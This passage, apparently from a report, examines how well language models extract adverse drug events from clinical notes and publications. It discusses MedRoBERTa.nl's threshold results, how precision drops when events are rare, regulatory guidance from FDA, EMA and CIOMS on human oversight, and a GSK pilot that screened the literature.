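Murphy and colleagues call this performance modest but still a great improvement on structured reporting, which they estimate captures 6% to 33% of ADEs. The comparison is loose because that estimate is based on studies from 1993 and 1995 and covers all ADEs that occur in a hospital, while the model's figures cover only those that doctors wrote down.

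#### Letters from other hospitals

The 100 discharge letters from two other hospitals are a better test, because they come from different doctors, patients and wards. An expert panel had confirmed an ADE in 36 of them. MedRoBERTa.nl's published precision is 0.79 at the F1 threshold and 0.74 at the F2 threshold but, like the published recall of 0.67 and 0.74, these figures seem to be averages over letters with and without an ADE. The table therefore uses the implied values for the ADE letters alone, and adds the precision to expect if only 2% of letters had an ADE:

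| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision, 36% with an ADE | Precision, 2% with an ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Best F2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The F2 threshold adds more false alarms for each extra ADE letter it finds when ADEs are rare. On the 100 letters, it finds about 10 more ADE letters and adds about 10 false alarms. In 10,000 letters of which 2% had an ADE, it would find about 55 more ADE letters and add about 1,500 false alarms, or about 27 for each extra ADE letter.

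The ranking of the two thresholds can reverse when ADEs are rare. On the 100 letters, the threshold chosen for F2 also has the better F1 (0.66 against 0.53). At 2%, the threshold chosen for F1 has the better F2 (0.30 against 0.24), because the other threshold's false alarms outweigh the extra ADEs it finds. A hospital should therefore choose its threshold on notes with about the same share of ADEs as the notes it plans to process. Murphy and colleagues chose theirs on notes that all contained an ADE, and they plan to design models better suited to notes without one.

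#### A puzzling result in the same study

The researchers also tested the models on other notes from the Amsterdam unit, some with an ADE and some without. They were surprised that MedRoBERTa.nl's recall was slightly lower at the F2 threshold (0.620) than at the F1 threshold (0.627), because F2 gives more weight to recall.

Averaging probably explains this too. If these figures also combine notes with and without an ADE, the F2 threshold raised recall for the ADE notes from about 0.43 to 0.79, but it also raised the share of ADE-free notes that were wrongly flagged from 17% to 55%. These changes almost cancel out in the average. With that many false alarms, the tool would save a pharmacist little reading.

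### What regulators expect

Recent documents from American and European regulators tie the required accuracy to the risk of each use. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, lists the processing of adverse drug reports as an example. It recommends matching a model's acceptance criteria and oversight to its risk, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

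By this reasoning, flags that a pharmacist checks carry less risk than entries written automatically, even if the same model produces both. The draft concerns information that supports regulatory decisions about a drug, so it would not normally apply to a hospital's review of its own notes.

Companies that use AI in drug safety must still review all the adverse drug experience information they receive, according to *CDER Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program (EDSTP)*, an FDA web page about meetings with such companies. A filter with a recall of 0.90 would hide one in ten relevant reports from human reviewers. The FDA page does not settle whether reading by software counts as review.

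*Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026) sets out ten short principles that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA agreed on. They cover the whole life of a drug, including safety monitoring after approval. Two are especially relevant to extraction. Developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with it, and they should monitor it on a schedule in case the data change. A high F1 for the model alone would not meet the first principle, because F1 does not measure what reviewers do with the output.

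The EMA plans more specific guidance on AI in drug safety, in question-and-answer form, and expects to consult the public on a draft in spring 2027, according to notes of a June 2026 meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Companies had asked for the guidance to cover validation, performance monitoring, human oversight and inspections.

#### CIOMS on human oversight

CIOMS gives the most practical advice, though as principles rather than fixed rules. It states that "some level of human oversight is always required". An organisation that wants to run a drug-safety process without human involvement should justify this with a risk assessment and have safeguards in place.

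The report describes three main arrangements. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision, as when a pharmacist reads each flagged note. With a "human on the loop", the system works by itself and people monitor it, for example by checking a sample of the entries behind a monthly count. With a "human in command", people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether and when to use it.

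CIOMS also recommends that organisations:

- set performance targets before testing, taking into account how well people do the same task
- keep a person in full control of the final output if the system cannot match human performance
- start with a high proportion of human checks and reduce it only as evidence of good performance builds up
- direct extra checks at whatever an update has changed

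Human performance is a sensible standard, but it is hard to establish for ADEs because annotators often disagree about them. A hospital would first have to measure how well its own pharmacists agree with one another.

Better models can also make oversight harder. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and that hallucinations can be convincing enough to deceive reviewers. It suggests including simulated false outputs in staff training to practise catching them. This difficulty matters most for entries in patients' records, because a model precise enough to be useful there would make few errors for reviewers to find.

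### A pilot at GSK

Few published measurements come from real use. Kim and colleagues found that most of the 83 studies in their review were retrospective, based on benchmarks or proofs of concept. They conclude that the evidence supports using language models for specific tasks under supervision, but not for making decisions independently.

Drug companies must search the scientific literature for harms linked to their products, and much of this work is manual. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* reports a small pilot at the drug company GSK, in which Glaser, Raghu and colleagues tested whether an unnamed commercial language model could do the first reading. They used 89 publications that a specialist had already assessed, and 25 of the abstracts contained an adverse event.

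The model identified every abstract correctly. It also identified all the articles with information about pregnancy or a possible safety signal. Its summaries of full articles were accurate in 84 of 89 cases, and the errors came from complex tables. It finished the batch in 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person.

A model can score perfectly on 89 abstracts and still have a fairly high error rate. A model with a true recall of 0.90 would find all 25 adverse events about 7% of the time. A model with a false alarm rate of 4% would also have about a 7% chance of correctly rejecting all 64 other abstracts. If only 2% of abstracts contained an adverse event, that false alarm rate would limit precision to about 34%, even with perfect recall.

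The 97% time saving is also theoretical, as Glaser and colleagues acknowledge. The 890-minute figure is based on ten minutes per article, and the 30-minute figure includes no human checking. Abstracts are also shorter and tidier than clinical notes, and authors who report an adverse event usually name the drug they suspect. The pilot supports a larger trial on a random sample of new publications, in which specialists also read the rejected ones. It does not yet justify GSK's longer-term aim of having people read less of the literature.
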